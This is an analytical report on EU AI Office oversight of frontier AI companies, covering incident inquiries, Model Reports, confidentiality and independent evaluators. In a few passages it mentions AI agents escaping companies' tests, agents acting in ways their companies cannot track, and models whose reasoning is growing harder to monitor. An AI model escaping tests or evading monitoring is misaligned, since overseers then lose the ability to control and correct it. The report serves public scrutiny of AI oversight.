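On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions specifically about the incidents. Officials had said on 31 July that they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". None of the reports on the questions gives their legal basis, so it is unclear whether they were formal requests.

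A Commission spokesperson described the questions to the news site Rapporteur, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

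Virkkunen explained the reason to ECO. She said that companies "always have to report" incidents and that the Commission had seen such reports, but that it did not have an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that incidents had also occurred at companies other than these two.

Incident reports were always unlikely to give an overall picture, because a company writes them one at a time and decides which incidents are serious enough to report. Suppose agents escaped from a company's tests 12 times in a year, and the company considered two of the escapes serious. The AI Office would receive two reports, which could both be complete and accurate. It would have to ask for the total to learn about the other ten and judge whether the company was right not to report them.

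The Commission's question about changed practices suggests that it did not yet fully know how the companies had responded to the breaches. But signatories must describe their response in an incident report, and must update their Model Report if an incident undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. The companies may not have finished their updates, or the Commission may have wanted more detail.

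The AI Office also shared some of its work with other EU bodies that month. At the AI Act Advisory Forum's second meeting on 16 November, it gave an update on enforcement and an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. According to Uuk, the AI Board, which represents the member states, heard a similar overview two days later. The scientific panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is not known whether the two overviews used confidential company reports or only public sources.

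### The report on risk responsibilities and the workshop

On 28 October, the European Commission published its report on how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk. The report interprets the Code's wording, context and purpose, compares its rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and makes recommendations based on the results. It includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for what, because that part of the Code most needs clarification.

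This could mean that companies had described their responsibilities poorly in their Frameworks. But Measure 8.1 is also difficult to interpret, and the report's stated method does not include comparing companies' submitted Frameworks. The checklist should still make the AI Office's questions more specific. For example, if a Framework showed that the executive who monitors risk also ran product development, the Office could point to the relevant item and ask the company to explain.

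The workshop planned for January 2027 could have a larger effect. It is about embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents much like that of an employee, over an extended period. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office asks experts:

- what qualifications embedded evaluators should have, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade them;
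- whether they should see internal models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and hear about new training methods in advance;
- how long they should stay, and how they and the company should settle disputes about the scope of the work;
- what they may publish, and when the company may delay or redact it.

Embedded evaluators could see some of what a Model Report leaves out. They might notice that a company had stopped testing after its first reassuring result, or that employees were using a shelved model. But the listed questions cover what evaluators may publish, not whether they should report to the AI Office. If they reported only to the company, the Office would still depend on the company to pass on their findings. The list is not exhaustive, so the workshop could also discuss this.

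The European Commission says the AI Office has also invited outside bidders to provide technical assistance, including evaluations of AI agents, to supplement its small evaluation unit.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of formal proceedings against a model provider, a model evaluation under Article 92, a requested safety measure or a fine. On 2 December, the Commission sent further requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

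In an open letter to EU leaders, the think tank The Future Society and others asked the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their compute and test results.

### Whether the requests point to gaps in the reports

Signatories' Model Reports already have to cover most of the subjects in the August safety questions, including security and outside evaluations. Why, then, did the Office raise them again?

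One possible answer is that the reports left gaps. A company can meet the Code's formal requirements with a brief description of its security, and the Office may have been unable to judge the security from that. Some large developers may not have sent a report. Meta has not signed the Code, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. A request to one of these companies would show that the Office does not receive reports from every large developer, but not that the reports it did receive were inadequate.

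The reports and dialogues may instead have helped the Office decide what to ask. The Office did not send everyone the same questions, and it considered earlier contact when choosing whom to ask. Some of the questions also sound like follow-ups. An official who had read an evaluator's recommendations would naturally ask what the company did about them. Mätzler, who knows the process from the providers' side, writes that the Office "has done its homework".

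However, neither explanation is needed to account for the August questions. An official could have drawn up the same list of subjects from Article 55 and the Code without reading any Model Reports. The Office may also have had a legal reason to ask for information it already had. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, whereas a misleading Model Report is primarily a breach of a voluntary commitment. It could therefore make sense to have a company confirm an important claim in a formal reply.

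The explanation that the Office asked because it lacked information is much more convincing for the November questions. Virkkunen said that incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture. The reports may still have helped the Office identify which companies to ask, but it could not tell from them how many incidents there had been.

The Office's November question about models that are harder to monitor may or may not have been based on a Model Report. If OpenAI had already explained in a Model Report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, the question was probably a follow-up. If the Office first learned of this from OpenAI's public statement in September, either the report left it out or OpenAI was not yet required to submit one.

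The wording of the August letters would help show whether the Office used the Model Reports when writing them. Suppose a company reported that two outside evaluators tested its model and that one had only five days. If the Office asked why that evaluator had so little time, it was clearly using the report. If it asked whether the company uses outside evaluators, it either had not read the report or wanted formal confirmation. Letters that differed from company to company would also suggest that the Office used the reports, while identical letters would suggest a standard questionnaire.

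Comparing each reply with the company's earlier reports would also help. If most of a reply was new and the Code had required the company to include it before, the report had a gap. If the new material went beyond what the Code requires, the report may have been adequate, and the Office may have been looking further into a particular problem. Companies that had never submitted a report would have nothing to compare, so the Commission would have to separate signatories from non-signatories before drawing a conclusion.

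## What outsiders can see and check

An outsider would need the Model Reports, the letters and the companies' replies to find out whether the AI Office used the reports when it wrote its August questions. None of these seem to be public. Some companies publish shorter accounts of the same subjects, which outsiders can use to check some of the companies' promises, but almost nothing about what the Office does with the confidential versions.

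### Confidentiality and public summaries

According to the summary in the *Code of Practice*, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the people who receive a company's information to keep it confidential, especially trade secrets and intellectual property, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55(3) extends this duty to information that companies supply about the risks of their most advanced models, so an official could not simply post a Model Report online.

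A company is free to publish its Model Report itself, and the Code allows a signatory to deliver the report to the AI Office "through a publicly accessible link". Few companies are likely to choose this option, because the Office must receive the report almost entirely unredacted, and publishing a company's full security measures would help attackers.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

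The Code does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, or when it is due. Outside researchers sometimes find mistakes that a company has missed, so a summary is arguably almost always useful. A company could argue instead that publishing one would add nothing, because it has already assessed the risks itself. The first view seems better, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. However, a summary would not help a member of the European Parliament find out whether the AI Office reads what it receives.

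The rules on training data are much firmer, because the law requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content using a template from the AI Office. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a framework for assessing the quality of these summaries, including whether they are clear and comprehensive. The Code has no template for summaries of Model Reports, so they would be harder to compare even if every company published one.

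### What companies have published

At least one signatory has published a summary expressly for the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes itself as the "publicly available summary" of the company's Framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) also requires OpenAI to publish a framework, and this document serves as that framework too. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

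Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the same Californian law. The framework covers the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess, but in a July 2026 overview, Anthropic describes it as serving "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and does not mention the Code. Some of what Europeans can read about these companies may therefore be public because of the Californian law.

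Both companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI treats its system cards as separate from its Model Reports, but a system card could still satisfy Measure 10.2 because the Code does not require a particular title for the summary.

### OpenAI's summary and the Code's requirements

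The table compares OpenAI's May 2026 summary with what the Code requires in a full Framework. A summary may leave things out, so an item missing from the right-hand column may still be in the confidential version.

| Required in the Framework | In OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|
| How the company assesses and limits risks | Present, in general terms |
| Trigger points for quick tests, with reasons | Shortened to two examples, without reasons |
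| Risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards needed at each tier | Absent; OpenAI describes its safeguards without linking them to tiers |
| When the company expects to reach the next tier | Absent |
| How outsiders, including governments, influence a decision to proceed | Shortened; experts may advise, but there is no process for governments |
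| Who is responsible for systemic risk | Shortened; the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has oversight, and further details are in the Preparedness Framework |
| How the company updates the Framework | Present, with a promise to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days |

OpenAI defines its tiers in words. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The company decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier, but the summary does not include these scores. So an outsider who reads in a system card that a model solved 35% of a set of hacking challenges cannot tell how close that is to OpenAI's limit. METR includes a numerical limit in its public example of a Framework, and that number would probably not help an attacker.

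The gap on harmful manipulation is more revealing because OpenAI explains it. The company writes that it is still early in developing an approach to this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. But the Code requires tiers for all four risks. OpenAI also refers to "this risk tier" without describing one, so the confidential version may contain a provisional tier. The public can't check whether it does, though the AI Office can.

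Outsiders can also compare the Code's wording with that of OpenAI's summary. Under the Code, a company can skip a six-monthly update on the grounds that nothing has changed only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are all the same as before. OpenAI writes that it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Suppose OpenAI gave a model access to a payment system without making it more capable. The Code would generally require an update, but under OpenAI's wording the company might not send one unless it thought the change had materially increased the risk.

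This may just be loose drafting. But a lawyer outside the company could find the difference in an afternoon and point it out to the AI Office, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had published nothing.

### Studies of the public documents

Researchers began comparing companies' practices with the Code before it was final. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

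The study came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, so it shows what companies had written before they signed. Stelling and colleagues did not intend it as a judgement on legal compliance. A company that has written a passage about outside evaluators may have a policy on them, but the passage doesn't show that the company gives them enough time.

In the same month, CSET wrote that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". CSET and the study can both be right, although they seem to conflict. For example, if five companies use outside evaluators and five others forecast their models' capabilities, both practices have precedents, but none of the ten companies does both.

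In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared measures from the final Code with the public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) covers how companies make decisions and assign responsibility, and its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers safeguards and security. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The frameworks date from April to September 2025, and since then Anthropic has revised its policy and OpenAI has published its summary for the Code.

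No study from 2026 seems to have tested whether signatories comply with the final Code. Anyone who attempted one would lack the confidential documents and struggle to decide what counts as compliance. The Code requires companies to meet the "state of the art" in several areas, including model evaluations. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who should decide, or how to settle competing claims. The invented company gave its model one attempt at each hacking challenge. A researcher might think state-of-the-art testing requires ten attempts, but could not cite a rule requiring that many.

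### How much secrecy is justified

The best reason for confidentiality is that the AI Office learns more. A random sample from a biological evaluation could contain instructions that would help someone make a pathogen, so a company could hardly include it in a public report. Companies also worry about competitors, and would describe a new training method as vaguely as the Code allowed if rivals could read the Model Report.

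But confidentiality also makes it hard to tell a careful regulator from an idle one. Commission officials say OpenAI told them about the Hugging Face breach before announcing it, but even Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, seems not to have known this. Researchers and customers have even less chance of following what the AI Office does. A hospital choosing between two models cannot find out whether the Office has serious doubts about either one's safeguards.

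Companies have argued for openness, at least in general terms. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the industry needs transparency frameworks that "hold companies accountable", and presented the Code as a baseline. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* was more reserved and warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. A duty to publish more would probably add to such concerns.

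Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what the reports contain from how the AI Office handles them. There are good reasons to keep test samples and security measures secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of reports the Office has received or how long it took to read them, because neither figure would help a thief. Publicity about an open inquiry could be unfair to a company that turns out to have followed the rules, but this only justifies delaying publication until the inquiry is over.

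### Ways to let outsiders check more

EU citizens and residents can use Regulation 1049/2001 to request documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend by another 15. It can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

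A request for a complete Model Report would almost certainly fail. A request for the general questions in the August letters, without company names or details from confidential reports, would have a better chance, especially after the AI Office finishes analysing the answers. The released letters could show whether the Office sent every company the same questionnaire. But if the Commission removed everything specific to a company, outsiders might lose the evidence that the Office had read that company's report.

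Independent evaluators can also check a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' chains of thought. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. It also may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

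Suppose evaluators tell the invented company on 14 June 2027 that its model solves 60% of the hacking challenges with ten attempts. They could normally publish the result by 26 July. Readers could compare it with the company's public summary and ask why the company had considered the risk acceptable.

This right is valuable because evaluators can use it without waiting for the AI Office to act. However, the company chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. It also does not have to offer this access for a risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The evaluators would not know what the company had told the Office. They could show that a model was more dangerous than the public had been led to believe, but the Office might have known this for weeks and already be dealing with it.

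Auditors could see more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. An auditor with access to a company's confidential Framework could publish a short opinion on whether the company follows it, without revealing the details. The AI Office's planned workshop on embedded evaluators will also discuss what those evaluators may publish. But an audit of a company would not normally examine how the Office had responded to the company's reports. To check that, Parliament could ask for a few of its members to read selected reports and the Office's notes on them, under a duty of secrecy.

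The Commission could also publish yearly statistics, which would be cheaper and does not seem to require a change in the law. These could include how many notifications and Model Reports arrived, how many were late, and how often the AI Office asked for more test samples. The figures would show whether the system was working as planned, which is hard to judge when there is no public list of the models concerned. They would reveal less about the quality of the AI Office's review, because they would not show how carefully officials read the reports.

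It would be more useful to know how often a company changed a test, a safeguard or a release date after the AI Office raised a concern, but this number is harder to publish anonymously. So few companies have these duties that journalists could probably work out which one had delayed a release. The Commission could reduce this risk by combining the three kinds of change into one figure and publishing it some months after the year ends.
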